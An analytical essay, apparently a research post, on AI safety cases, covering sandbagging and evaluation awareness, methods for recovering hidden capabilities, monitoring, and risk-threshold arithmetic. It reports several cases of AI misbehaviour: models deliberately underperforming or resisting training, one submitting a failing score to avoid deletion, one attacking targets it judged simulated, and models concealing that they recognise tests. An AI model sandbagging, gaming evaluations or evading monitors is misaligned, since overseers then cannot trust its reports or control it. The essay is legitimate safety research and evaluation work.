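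Testers can't try tools that don't exist yet, so they need to leave a margin for later improvement. Anthropic asked its staff what Opus 4.6 could do with three months of improvements to its tools, and METR's 2025 estimate for OpenAI's models extended six months ahead. A developer could also base the margin on earlier models. If better tools typically doubled those models' scores within a year of release, a new model would need to score less than half the threshold at release to stay below it for that year.

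### Three replies to sandbagging

Balesni and colleagues suggest three ways to argue that a model did not sandbag: the model is unable to sandbag, the testers would have caught it sandbagging, or the testers prevented it from doing so.

The usual argument that a model cannot sandbag is that it cannot scheme. This argument is little help to a developer who has turned to harm inability because the model can scheme. It is also circular when the test measures an ability that sandbagging itself requires. The agents in *CTRL-ALT-DECEIT* could already lower their performance to a level the researchers chose.

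Testers can check for sandbagging by reading the model's reasoning during the test. Anthropic used this kind of evidence for Claude Mythos 5.1, reporting that its monitoring had found no sandbagging. The evidence is good only if the model has to write down its plan in a form that the monitor understands. Balesni and colleagues thought that if a model could scheme without writing anything down, monitoring could not support the argument unless researchers learned to read the model's internal processing. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026) reported that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models were weakening, some of them faster than AISI had expected.

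Researchers have tried to detect signs of deception with probes, which are simple classifiers applied to a model's activations (the numbers it computes as it processes text). According to the survey in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026), probes give different results on different models and often fail on kinds of deception they weren't built to detect.

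Testers can also check whether a model is holding back by giving it the same tasks under two descriptions. *Propensities Please* (2026) told a model that high scores on dangerous-capability tests would lead to its modification, then gave it harmless tasks, either alone or with a note presenting them as part of a fictional test of its ability to sabotage research. A model that does worse with the note is probably holding back. But when the tasks are actually dangerous, a model might recognise this from their content and do equally badly with or without the note.

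### Training on half the tasks

The main way to prevent sandbagging is to train the model on good solutions before testing it. The procedure has five steps:

1. Collect a large set of tasks that measure the ability, with a good solution to each.
2. Divide the tasks into two halves at random.
3. Fine-tune the model on the tasks and solutions in one half.
4. Test the model on the other half, which it has not seen.
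5. Use this score, rather than the one from before the training, as the estimate of its ability.

The random split makes the two halves of the tasks alike. If training has taught the model to produce good solutions to one half, it should produce them for the other half too, unless it can tell the two apart. Testing on unseen tasks also prevents the model from getting a high score by memorising the answers.

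Suppose the model solves 10 of 100 test tasks before it is trained on examples. If it solves 12 afterwards, it probably lacks the ability. If it solves 70, it may have been hiding the ability or learned it quickly from the examples. Which of these happened matters for judging the model's goals, but much less for an absolute inability claim, because anyone who stole the model could train it the same way.

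### Experiments on models with hidden abilities

Researchers test methods for recovering hidden abilities on models deliberately trained to underperform. In 2024, Greenblatt and colleagues created "password-locked" models, which imitated a weaker model unless the prompt contained a password, so the researchers could use the password to confirm that the ability was still there. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) recounts that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, largely recovered the hidden abilities, and that fine-tuning on good solutions did so reliably.

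AISI and its partners then made the problem harder by mixing sandbagging models with honest ones. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes a contest in which a red team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on some tests, and a blue team had to identify the sandbaggers. The red team also gave models harmless quirks, such as switching languages, to mislead the blue team.

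The blue team first spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and using probes. It classified only one of the five models correctly, missing a sandbagger and wrongly flagging all three honest models. With another 80 person-hours and the ability to train the models, it got two right, slightly fewer than random guessing would get on average.

The training was much better at recovering abilities than at identifying sandbaggers. Training on a single correct example of the test task restored every sandbagger's full performance. It also raised the scores of some honest models, so the blue team could not treat an improvement as proof of sandbagging. Training on examples from other tests did not work, so testers need good solutions to the kind of task they are worried about.

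These results come from one blue team and only ten models, including those used in a practice game. The tests also had clear right answers. Taylor and colleagues warn that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than a model that sandbags in pursuit of its own goals.

In 2026 researchers recovered hidden abilities without any further training. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, compared a model's activations when it answered honestly with those when it sandbagged. The average difference gave them a direction, and they moved the model to its honest position along that direction:

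new activations = h − (h · v)v + tv

Here h stands for the original activations, v is the direction (scaled to length one), and t is the honest position. The subtraction removes the model's current position along the direction, and the last term replaces it with the honest one.

In eleven password-locked models, this edit recovered between 94 and 101 per cent of the gap between sandbagged and honest performance. It also worked on a small model trained by reinforcement learning to give wrong answers when signs of a test were present. Those signs cut the model's accuracy from 85 per cent to 4 per cent, and the edit recovered about 99 per cent of the difference.

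The edit raised accuracy only if it was large enough. In one model the researchers examined closely, accuracy stayed low until they moved the activations about 61 per cent of the way to the honest position, and then rose sharply. A tester who tried a smaller edit would have seen no improvement and might have concluded that the model had no hidden ability.

The method also recovered only 44 per cent of the gap in one model from an earlier study, and it failed on models whose training causes a new disruption to their internal processing on each run. A direction that undoes one kind of sandbagging does not undo others. The tester also needs a few examples of the model behaving honestly. These can be harmless, because a direction found with school science questions also unlocked hazardous knowledge. But a tester who doesn't know what causes a model to sandbag may not know which of its answers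 are honest.

### When the training could fail

Fine-tuning on good solutions works only if those solutions are at least as good as the model's own best work. If they came from another model that was sandbagging, the training would teach poor performance. The solutions also have to suit the model. Balesni and colleagues imagine a model that solves physics problems best by running simulations. If all the example solutions use exact mathematics, training on them could steer the model away from its strongest method and lower its score.

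Examples from a smaller model can be good enough to restore a larger model's hidden abilities. Jang and colleagues trained a model to write faulty code when it saw signs of a safety test, then returned it to its normal level by fine-tuning it on the best solutions from a much smaller model. But the smaller model could already solve many of these tasks. Good examples are likely to be scarcest for the hardest tasks, such as attacking well-protected software, where a model may already be better than most of the people who could write solutions.

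Without good examples, testers can use reinforcement learning instead, but a model may be able to resist it. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever the model does in its successful attempts, so it has nothing to strengthen if the model never makes a good attempt. Jang and colleagues call it exploration hacking when a model deliberately exploits this weakness.

Researchers trained a coding model to underperform when there were signs of a safety test. It normally passed about 65 per cent of the test cases, but only about 20 per cent when those signs were present. Its score on the training tasks stayed flat throughout reinforcement learning, while a version trained less heavily to underperform improved to two or three times its initial score. On biology questions, another model became less accurate under reinforcement learning when a test label was present, even though the training rewarded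 accuracy.

Training on good solutions overcame the resistance in both cases. The coding model needed about 100 training steps. For the biology model, 10 steps raised accuracy on the labelled questions from 80 to 98 per cent. If reinforcement learning fails to bring out an ability, that is therefore weaker evidence that the model lacks it than if training on good solutions fails.

The researchers had trained these models to resist, and monitors could detect them, partly because the models wrote out their plans. Leading models that had not been trained to resist sometimes reasoned about limiting what they tried when they had enough information about how their training worked. Jang and colleagues found that these models were held back more by disinclination to act on such a strategy than by inability to devise one. To resist fine-tuning on good solutions, a model would have to influence how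 the training changed its weights, which is called gradient hacking. Balesni and colleagues thought this might be far beyond the systems of 2024, but recommended testing for early signs of it.

Long tasks are the least certain case. A multiple-choice test can closely match the training examples, but when a model works for hours, each action changes the situation in which it takes the next one. If each step has a 1 per cent chance of departing from the training examples, about 87 per cent of 200-step tasks will include at least one departure. Balesni and colleagues worry that an advanced model might notice such a departure, perhaps by recognising its own writing, and start to sandbag again. The experiments on locked models mostly used short questions and programming exercises, so they provide little evidence about tasks as long as a network attack.

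Ordinary training can also make sandbagging less likely. Anthropic had trained Opus 4.6 to do well on mathematics and software tasks like those in its capability tests, so it considered sandbagging on those tests unlikely. It found sandbagging harder to rule out on sabotage tests, where it relied on its expectation that the model had no dangerous goals. A harm inability argument assumes that the model is scheming, so it can't rely on that expectation.

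### Looking for unexpected dips

A developer can also compare a model with earlier ones. Balesni and colleagues suggest testing a series of models whose general ability increases in even steps, measured for instance by the computing power used to train them. Suppose successive models score 10, 18, 27 and 36 per cent on a hacking test. If the next model is better at everything else but scores only 29 per cent, it may be sandbagging, and the developer should investigate. A score that stops rising could also be a warning sign.

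If a new design makes a model much more capable than its predecessors, the developer can test smaller versions of it to fill the gap in capability between them. The models must otherwise be comparable, and the ability must grow predictably enough for an unexpectedly low score to be noticeable.

Scores can dip without sandbagging because a newer model is not always better at everything, as Claude Opus 4 showed when it had to hide a side task. A capable sandbagger could also avoid causing a dip. In the example above, a model able to score 80 per cent could aim for 45 and appear to follow the trend. The check is therefore most useful against a model that hides its ability clumsily.

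### Does the model know that it is being tested?

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise a test. A pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on research that UK AISI summarises in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). Models do not always reveal such suspicions. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that in earlier AISI tests, Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80 per cent of the time but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3 per cent of interactions.

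Awareness is a direct threat to propensity tests, which are supposed to show how a model behaves when it thinks the situation is real. Suppose a model misbehaves 20 per cent of the time when it believes a situation is real, and never when it believes it is being tested. If it recognises 96 per cent of tests, the testers will see it misbehave in only 0.8 per cent of them. (Considering the possibility of a test is weaker than believing it, so the figure for Mythos 5.2 does not imply an error this large.)

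It is also hard to tell how much awareness of being tested changes behaviour. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, notes that Anthropic found signs of awareness influencing a choice in 43 per cent of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. Anthropic did not report whether the choices became better or worse. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about why newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in studies of the July incident. The improvement may have come from better training or from recognising the test.

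A capability test is less vulnerable to a model's awareness of being tested, because the testers want the model to do its best, and it can do so while knowing that it is in a test. This awareness may even lead a model to show an ability it would not otherwise use. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that Mythos 5 often justified its attacks by reasoning that the people it targeted were simulated. A more cautious model might not have attacked, and the testers would then not have seen what it could do.

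Knowing it is being tested lowers a model's capability score only if the model also wants to hide its ability. IAPS describes a model that worked out all the correct answers and then submitted a failing score to avoid deletion, although nobody had told it to preserve itself. A developer claiming harm inability has to assume such a motive, because a scheming model would have good reason to avoid a score that led to restrictions. So the developer can't dismiss test awareness as a problem only for propensity tests.

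Anthropic tries to make its models less aware that they are being tested by making its tests more realistic and by suppressing the internal activity associated with recognising a test. It ran most of its important alignment tests of Opus 4.6 both with and without this suppression. Outside testers can suppress this activity only if the developer gives them access to the model's internals. Apollo Research (2026) argues that they will need this access to deal with awareness that a model does not put into words.

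## How low must the probability of harm given scheming be?

Even a careful developer may be wrong about what its model can do, because a test can miss a route to harm and a model can hide an ability. Some chance of harm therefore remains if the model schemes. How low that chance must be depends on how much total risk is tolerable and how likely the model is to scheme.

### The required bound

Balesni and colleagues split the risk into three factors, and the first two multiplied together give the probability that the model schemes. The risk is then:

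P(harm from scheming) = P(scheming) × P(harm given scheming)

If this may not exceed some tolerated risk, then:

P(harm given scheming) ≤ tolerated risk / P(scheming)

Suppose the tolerated risk is 0.1 per cent. A developer that puts the probability of scheming at 10 per cent has to show that the probability of harm given scheming is at most 1 per cent. If the developer assumes that the model will scheme, it has to show that the probability of harm given scheming is at most 0.1 per cent.

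| Tolerated risk | Bound if scheming is 3% likely | Bound if scheming is 10% likely | Bound if scheming is certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 33% | 10% | 1% |
| 0.25% | 8% | 2.5% | 0.25% |
| 0.1% | 3% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 0.01% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.01% |

A pure harm inability argument uses no evidence about the model's goals, so it has to meet the bound in the last column, which is the strictest in every row. A developer can loosen the bound with evidence that the model probably won't scheme, but the safety case then depends on that evidence. If the developer estimates a 10 per cent chance of scheming and the true figure is 50 per cent, a model that just meets the 1 per cent bound carries five times the tolerated risk.

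Ryan Greenblatt, who led the work on password-locked models, has suggested rough figures for a future AI that outperforms top human experts at nearly all intellectual work. Greenblatt would accept a total existential risk of about 0.25 per cent over the lifetime of an AI company. Greenblatt saw only about a 15 per cent chance that all the evidence about scheming would turn out to be favourable, in which case the estimated probability that such an AI was scheming might fall to about 3 per cent. Dividing 0.25 by 3 gives an upper bound of about 8 per cent on the probability of harm given scheming.

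The 0.25 per cent has to cover every existential risk the company creates, including theft of the model's weights and a seizure of power by its own staff. If the company allots half of that to scheming, the bound on the probability of harm given scheming falls to about 4 per cent. If it also divides that half evenly among ten successive models, each has to meet a bound of about 0.4 per cent.

### Who decides how much risk to tolerate?

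Older industries have had regulators to set such limits for decades.

| Field | Limit or benchmark | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Airliners (US and Europe) | 1 in a billion per flight hour | Each kind of catastrophic failure in the aircraft's systems |
| Nuclear power (US) | 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year | Serious damage to the reactor core |
| Major industrial sites (UK) | 1 in 5,000 per year | An accident that kills 50 or more people |
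| AI (Greenblatt's proposal) | 1 in 400 over a company's lifetime | Existential catastrophe |

The aviation figure came from the accident record. Aircraft had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and system failures caused about a tenth of these. That gave a limit of one in 10 million per flight hour for all such failures combined. Regulators assumed that an aircraft had about a hundred ways to fail catastrophically, so they allowed each a hundredth of that limit, or one in a billion per flight hour. AI has no record of catastrophes to start from, but a developer that identified several routes to harm would also have to divide its total acceptable risk among them.

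Whether a risk limit applies to each company or to the whole industry matters as much as its size. If 400 reactors each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of core damage per year, there would be one such accident every 25 years on average. Ten AI companies that each used up a 0.25 per cent allowance would together create a risk of about 2.5 per cent. Greenblatt would prefer a single budget for the whole industry, with each company taking a share.

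Greenblatt's figure is high for so severe a harm. Greenblatt expects an existential catastrophe from AI to kill slightly less than half of humanity on average, so a 0.25 per cent chance amounts to roughly 10 million expected deaths. Greenblatt defends it by arguing that delaying advanced AI also leads to deaths, because about 0.7 per cent of the world's population dies each year and the technology might prevent some of those deaths. Greenblatt is also sympathetic to a limit of 1 per cent. Someone who doubts that AI will save many lives, or who gives great weight to future generations, would set a much lower limit.

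AI companies currently make this choice largely by themselves. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets the company's rules for writing risk reports and having outsiders review them, and Anthropic can rewrite the policy. Mowshowitz notes that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee Anthropic, could have requested an external review of the August report but had not. Mowshowitz also expects that if a model crossed a company's threshold in a way that seemed harmless, the company would change the threshold or find a way to ignore it.

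Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung argued in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) that regulators should ultimately set limits on risk. A company that sets its own limit gains most of the profit from a risky release, while the public bears most of the risk.

A company can also choose which risk to compare with the limit. Anthropic's August report considers both the absolute risk from its models and the marginal risk, meaning the risk they add given that other companies have similar models. The marginal standard is easier to meet, because if five companies had equally dangerous models, each might truthfully claim that withdrawing its own would barely reduce the danger.

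### What a run of failures can show

Suppose a model attempts a harmful act in simulation n times and always fails. If its true chance of success is p and the attempts are independent, the probability of no successes is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers can reject any value of p that makes this probability less than 5 per cent. The highest value they cannot reject, called the 95 per cent upper bound, is about 3/n.

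A bound of 1 per cent therefore requires about 300 attempts with no success, and a bound of 0.1 per cent requires about 3,000. Most published tests of long tasks are far smaller. A model that failed ten times out of ten on one of AISI's simulated networks could still have a 26 per cent chance of success per attempt. METR gave Claude Mythos 5 only 38 software tasks, and the model solved some of them, so this calculation does not apply to its results. If it had failed all 38, the upper bound would have been about 8 per cent, roughly what Greenblatt's favourable figures allow.

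Making the attempts independent and representative is harder than paying for them. At late-2026 prices, 3,000 attempts of 100 million tokens each would cost between $2.4 million and $12 million, which a leading AI company could afford for a few scenarios.

Running one task many times mostly reveals how the model does on that task. If testers run 30 different tasks ten times each, they have 300 results but much less than 300 results' worth of information. A standard approximation is:

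effective number of trials = n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

Here m is the number of runs per task, and r measures how similar results on the same task are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). With ten runs per task and r at 0.5, the 300 runs are equivalent to about 55 independent runs, so the upper bound rises from 1 per cent to about 5.5 per cent.

The test tasks are also not a random sample of the opportunities a model will meet, because testers choose tasks they can build and mark. A scheming model could wait for the opportunity that suited it best. Suppose a model would succeed in only one situation out of 1,000. Its average success rate is 0.1 per cent, but if it can recognise that situation and wait for it, it will almost certainly succeed. Claude Mythos Preview was not good at this kind of judgement in Anthropic's tests, but a later model may be.

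These limits are most serious when a run of failures is the only evidence. We can tell that GPT-2 can't disable a power grid without running 3,000 simulated attacks, because it fails at far easier tasks. A developer can use the same reasoning for a stronger model. If the model fails all 300 attempts at an easy task that the harm requires, its chance of doing that task is below about 1 per cent. If the developer can also show that a model able to do the easy task would complete the whole harmful act at most one time in ten, the chance of the harmful act is below about 0.1 per cent. But the one-in-ten figure would probably be a judgement, since testing it would require a model that could do the easy task.

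Some statisticians would instead calculate the expected success rate, which is less pessimistic than an upper limit. If every success rate from 0 to 100 per cent seemed equally likely before the trials, the expected rate after n failures and no successes is 1/(n + 2), or about 0.33 per cent after 300 failures. This average may suit the required bound better, because the bound is itself about an overall probability. Using it would cut the number of trials needed by about two-thirds, but only if one accepts the starting assumption.

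### Many chances to succeed

The required bound covers everything a model does over its lifetime, while a test usually measures a single attempt. If a model has a chance p of causing harm each time it tries, its chance of doing so at least once in N independent attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe on each attempt and makes 10,000 attempts over its lifetime, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63 per cent. To keep that chance below 1 per cent, the developer needs a chance of about one in a million per attempt. Showing this by repeated trials alone would take about 3 million failed attempts in a row. In a harm inability argument, the developer can't assume fewer attempts on the grounds that staff would notice the early failures and shut the model down.

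Anthropic's search for break-ins shows how easily a test can miss rare events. The company first found three incidents in about 141,000 runs, or one in 47,000. If incidents occurred at random at that rate, a test of 3,000 runs would have a 94 per cent chance of containing none. (The rate reflects a configuration error and the models' choices as well as their ability, so it is not the chance that a determined attack would succeed.)

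A search that finds no incidents may also have missed some. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the original search missed a set of transcripts in which models had internet access. Staff found the missing set, which contained the fourth incident, while gathering transcripts for METR. If a search catches only half of all incidents, finding none in n runs gives an upper bound on the incident rate of about 6/n instead of 3/n.

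### Why "given scheming" changes the evidence

The bound is on the probability of harm given scheming, so the developer has to ask what results its tests would have produced if the model had been scheming during testing, which can differ greatly from the actual results.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a developer thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that its model is capable of the harm. It has a test that never flags an incapable model and catches a capable one 90 per cent of the time. If the test flags nothing, the chance that the model is capable falls to:

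(0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8) ≈ 2.4 per cent

But the developer probably measured the 90 per cent on models that were doing their best. A scheming model has a reason to underperform, and the test might catch a capable one only 30 per cent of the time. The calculation becomes:

(0.2 × 0.7) / (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8) ≈ 15 per cent

The developer sees the same result in both cases but learns very little in the second. Repeating the test would help only if the model sometimes failed to hide its ability. Ten independent tests that each caught 30 per cent of capable schemers would bring the chance below 1 per cent. If the model hid its ability every time, the chance would stay at 15 per cent however often the developer repeated the test.

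With a single test, the developer would have to catch about 96 per cent of capable scheming models to reach 1 per cent, and 99.6 per cent to reach 0.1 per cent. These requirements are somewhat stricter than necessary, because a capable model might still fail to cause harm. Training on good solutions may be that reliable, but nobody has shown it. By the 3/n rule, researchers would have to unlock about 75 sandbagging models in a row to be confident of a 96 per cent catch rate. Experiments on hidden abilities have typically involved about ten models, which the researchers had made to underperform.

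Scheming may also affect the 20 per cent starting figure. Scheming takes planning and an understanding of one's situation, which are also useful for causing harm, so a model that schemes is more likely than average to be a capable one. Suppose that capable models scheme 30 per cent of the time and incapable ones 5 per cent. The overall chance of scheming is then 10 per cent:

0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.1

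Capable models account for 0.06 of the 0.1 probability of scheming. If the model is scheming, the chance that it is capable is therefore 60 per cent before any test, rather than 20 per cent. A clean result on the test that catches 30 per cent of capable schemers lowers this only to about 51 per cent. A developer that estimated the chances of scheming and capability separately and multiplied them would miss this connection and underestimate the risk.

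### Doubt about the argument itself

All these calculations assume that the safety case is sound. In *Probing the Improbable* (2010), the philosophers Toby Ord and Rafaela Hillerbrand and the neuroscientist Anders Sandberg pointed out that when an argument yields a very small probability, the chance that the argument is wrong may be much larger than the probability itself. They wrote the total as:

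P(harm) = P(harm if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(harm if it is unsound) × P(unsound)

Suppose a developer estimates the probability of harm given scheming at 0.1 per cent. It thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that its argument is unsound, in which case it would put the probability of harm at 20 per cent. The total is:

0.001 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.05 ≈ 1.1 per cent

If the tolerated risk is 0.1 per cent and the chance of scheming is 10 per cent, the probability of harm given scheming can be at most 1 per cent. The developer's original estimate was 0.1 per cent, a tenth of that bound. A 5 per cent doubt about the argument is enough to raise the estimate elevenfold to 1.1 per cent, which exceeds the bound.

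More than nine-tenths of the total probability comes from the possibility that the argument is unsound. If the developer ran enough tests to lower its estimate of the probability of harm if the argument is sound from 0.1 per cent to zero, the total would still be 1 per cent. The developer would do better to spend the money on outside reviewers. To bring the total down to 0.2 per cent, it would have to be about 99.5 per cent sure that its argument is sound, and even 95 per cent can be hard to reach when a case has many separate claims.

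Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg distinguish errors in the underlying theory, in the model based on it, and in the calculation. Castle Bravo, an American nuclear test in 1954, exploded with a force of 15 megatons instead of the expected 6 or so. Its designers had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute to the reaction, so their prediction would have failed even if their arithmetic had been perfect.

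AI safety cases have had similar problems. Google DeepMind's theory that severe harm requires exceptional stealth had counterexamples, and methodological errors affected Anthropic's SHADE-Arena results for Opus 4.6. Anthropic's February rating for known weapons also relied on the filters that, as The Next Web reported, had been off for millions of chats.

The size of the correction depends on the 20 per cent probability of harm if the argument is unsound, which is also a guess. An unsound argument can still have a true conclusion, so the developer should use the probability it would give if it had never seen the argument. This might be 0.01 per cent for a weak model, in which case doubts about the argument would hardly matter, but it could be well above 20 per cent for a model that can already break into company networks.

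### Anthropic's estimate in words

In its August 2026 report, Anthropic breaks the risk down much as Balesni and colleagues do, but it estimates expected harm rather than the probability of harm. It separates misalignment it already knows about from severe misalignment it has not found. It then divides the unknown kind into pervasive misalignment, which would show up in a wide range of situations, and context-dependent misalignment, which would appear only in particular ones. For each kind:

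expected harm = P(it occurs) × harm if it occurs × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

| Kind of misalignment | Anthropic's view of the danger | Anthropic's view of the safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Expected harm is low | Likely to prevent a catastrophe |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very unlikely to exist | Somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe |
| Unknown, severe and context-dependent | Expected harm is low | Likely to prevent a catastrophe |

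A harm inability argument would lower the middle factor, the harm that would occur without safeguards. Anthropic does not rate this factor separately for unknown pervasive misalignment. It relies instead on such misalignment being very unlikely and on its safeguards working at least some of the time.

Mowshowitz calls the breakdown an accounting identity, true by definition but useful only to someone who can measure its parts. Mowshowitz also disputes that safeguards are somewhat likely to work against unknown pervasive misalignment. If a model were misaligned in most situations and nobody had noticed, the company's checks would already have failed, so there would be less reason to trust its other safeguards. Trusting them as much as usual would be the same mistake as using a test's ordinary catch rate for a scheming model. The last factor has to be estimated for a world in which the misalignment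 exists and has gone unnoticed.

Anthropic's reasoning led to a rating of "very low" for the risks its main argument covers, but the company raised this to "low" because of increased uncertainty. This is a verbal version of the correction that Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg recommend. Mowshowitz agrees with the change and adds that the overall rating could not have been lower than "low" in any case. Anthropic separately rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as low, and the overall risk can't be lower than the risk from one source.

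Readers cannot tell how large the increase was. In the example above, doubt about the argument multiplied the risk by eleven, but a step from "very low" to "low" could mean a factor of two or a hundred. The earlier ratings are just as hard to compare. Bowman and colleagues used "very low" in October 2025, and in April 2026 Anthropic described the risk from Mythos Preview as "very low, but higher than for previous models", which gives the direction of the change but not its size.

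Probabilities expressed in words are also hard to multiply. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses "very unlikely" for any probability up to 10 per cent. If Anthropic meant the same, and if "somewhat likely" meant that safeguards would work 60 per cent of the time, the probability that a model had unknown pervasive misalignment and got past the safeguards could be up to 4 per cent. That would be 40 times a tolerated risk of 0.1 per cent, unless the model was also unable to do much harm. Anthropic probably means something much smaller than 10 per cent, but readers can't check this.

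### The case for and against numbers

People understand words for probability very differently. In 1951, American intelligence analysts reported a "serious possibility" that the Soviet bloc would invade Yugoslavia. When Sherman Kent, a senior analyst, asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what odds they meant, their answers ranged from 20 to 80 per cent. Similarly, METR and Anthropic agree that the risk from automated research was "low" in July 2026, but one could have meant 1 in 100 and the other 1 in 10,000.

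Numbers would reveal such differences and show which factor caused them. They would also let outsiders compare a company's estimate with the views of its staff. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* reports one such view. The researcher's estimate covers AI as a whole rather than a particular model, so it doesn't contradict Anthropic's ratings. But it is at least 40 times the 0.25 per cent that Greenblatt would allow a single company, and readers might want to know how much of the risk the researcher attributes to Anthropic.

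The main objection to using numbers, raised by Balesni and colleagues, is that current estimates would be badly calibrated. A developer that estimated a 0.1 per cent probability of catastrophe for each of a thousand models should see about one catastrophe, so nobody can check the accuracy of such estimates before it is too late. A precise figure may also get more trust than it deserves. And a developer under pressure to release a model could adjust several uncertain inputs slightly until their product fell below the limit.

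Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung propose a compromise in which companies decide how much risk is too much, use that figure to help set limits on what a model may be able to do, and base most decisions on those limits, because abilities are easier to test than risks. The risk figure becomes less prominent, but the company still has to explain why a model just below the ability limit would also be below the risk limit.

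Greenblatt worries instead that companies would carry on even if they could not show that the risk was below 0.25 per cent. A pass-or-fail safety case would then change little. An honest estimate of a 5 per cent risk might be more useful, because it could alert governments and help the company choose between safeguards.

The objections apply much more strongly to estimating risk than to stating the requirement. The developer decides how much risk to tolerate, so that figure can't be miscalibrated, and it can choose a cautious figure for the probability of scheming without claiming to know the true one. These two figures determine the bound that the tests have to meet. If the bound is 0.1 per cent and the developer has 40 failed attempts at a task unlike the real harm, a reviewer can see that most of the confidence must come from other evidence, and can ask what it is.

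## For which models and settings can the argument still be made?

Developers can still rely mainly on inability for some weaker models, some confined uses and some kinds of harm. For its strongest models, Anthropic now relies mostly on other evidence. It argues that these models are poor at hiding what they do, that they probably have no dangerous goals, and that its safeguards would stop most attempts at harm.

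### From inability to a mixed argument

In August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". The company cited recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

Anthropic draws on four kinds of evidence about its models' goals. It thinks its experience with earlier models and its alignment tests each make severe, pervasive misalignment "unlikely". It thinks its experiments in training models to be misaligned and its review of how it trained the current models each make it "somewhat unlikely". It concludes that all four together make it "very unlikely".

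Several modest pieces of evidence can together support a strong conclusion if they would not all be wrong for the same reason. Here they might all be wrong for the same reason, because a misaligned model that was very good at hiding its misalignment could pass the alignment tests and also behave well during training. Mowshowitz notes Anthropic's concession that many of its claims would fail if its models had strong covert capabilities. Many of the safeguards would also be less effective, since they depend on someone noticing bad behaviour.

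The table uses invented figures to show how much this shared weakness could matter.

| | Model hides badly | Model hides well |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that this is the case | 90% | 10% |
| Chance that it has dangerous goals despite clean tests | 1% | 10% |
| Chance that safeguards fail, if it has such goals | 5% | 60% |
| Chance of dangerous goals and failed safeguards | 0.05% | 6% |

The overall chance is 0.9 × 0.05 per cent plus 0.1 × 6 per cent, or about 0.65 per cent, and almost all of it comes from the unlikely case in which the model hides well. A developer that averaged each factor separately and then multiplied the averages would get 0.2 per cent, less than a third of the true figure.

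Poor covert ability may sound like a form of harm inability, but a model can only fail to hide if somebody is looking. Suppose people or software check a share c of the model's work, each check has a chance d of catching an attempt at harm, and the model makes k independent attempts. Then:

P(nobody notices any attempt) = (1 − c × d)ᵏ

If the developer checks half the work and catches 90 per cent of the attempts it checks, a model that makes five attempts has about a 5 per cent chance of escaping notice. If the developer checks only a twentieth of the work, the chance is about 79 per cent. If the developer checks nothing, the model always escapes notice, however clumsy it is. Because a model's chance of escaping notice depends on how much the developer checks, a claim about covert ability belongs in a harm control argument.

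Anthropic was already combining inability with oversight in February, when it wrote that it would consider serious sabotage very unlikely if models could not reliably do complex technical tasks and people were heavily involved in reviewing their work. It would consider such harm highly plausible if models routinely did significant technical work with very little oversight, as senior employees do. Its staff now heavily use an unreleased model called Model 2 to write software, generate training data and automate other engineering work, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). That is closer to the second description, although Anthropic automatically monitors internal use.

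A mixed argument also depends on how well the company runs its safeguards. In April, Anthropic disclosed errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. It did not think they posed significant risks with Mythos Preview, but said the same standard of rigour would not be enough for more capable models. According to Mowshowitz, the August report disclosed a case of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources. Mowshowitz also doubts that Anthropic would notice a misbehaving model promptly, because the company found its models' break-ins only after OpenAI's disclosure prompted a search.

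In October, Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed Anthropic's case on METR's behalf. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk was low. This supports Anthropic's rating more than the argument behind it. The reviewers began work before Anthropic announced new arrangements for independent evaluators, and they had less access than Anthropic promises under those arrangements.

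OpenAI has made a similar change for hacking. Because GPT-6 Astra has reached the critical threshold, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during the model's development as well as at release. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* plans for the change in advance. It proposes automated monitoring of a model's written reasoning once the model has enough situational awareness and stealth that the company can no longer rule out its undermining human control. It also says this will no longer be enough if models can reason in ways people cannot monitor.

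### Small and specialised models

A developer can still argue harm inability for a model that fails easy tasks even after fine-tuning and with good tools. A model's size alone is a poor guide to what it can do. One small model became about as persuasive as GPT-4o after extra training, and a model that runs on a single chip copied itself across four countries. The developer therefore has to show, with a margin of safety, that the particular model is weak.

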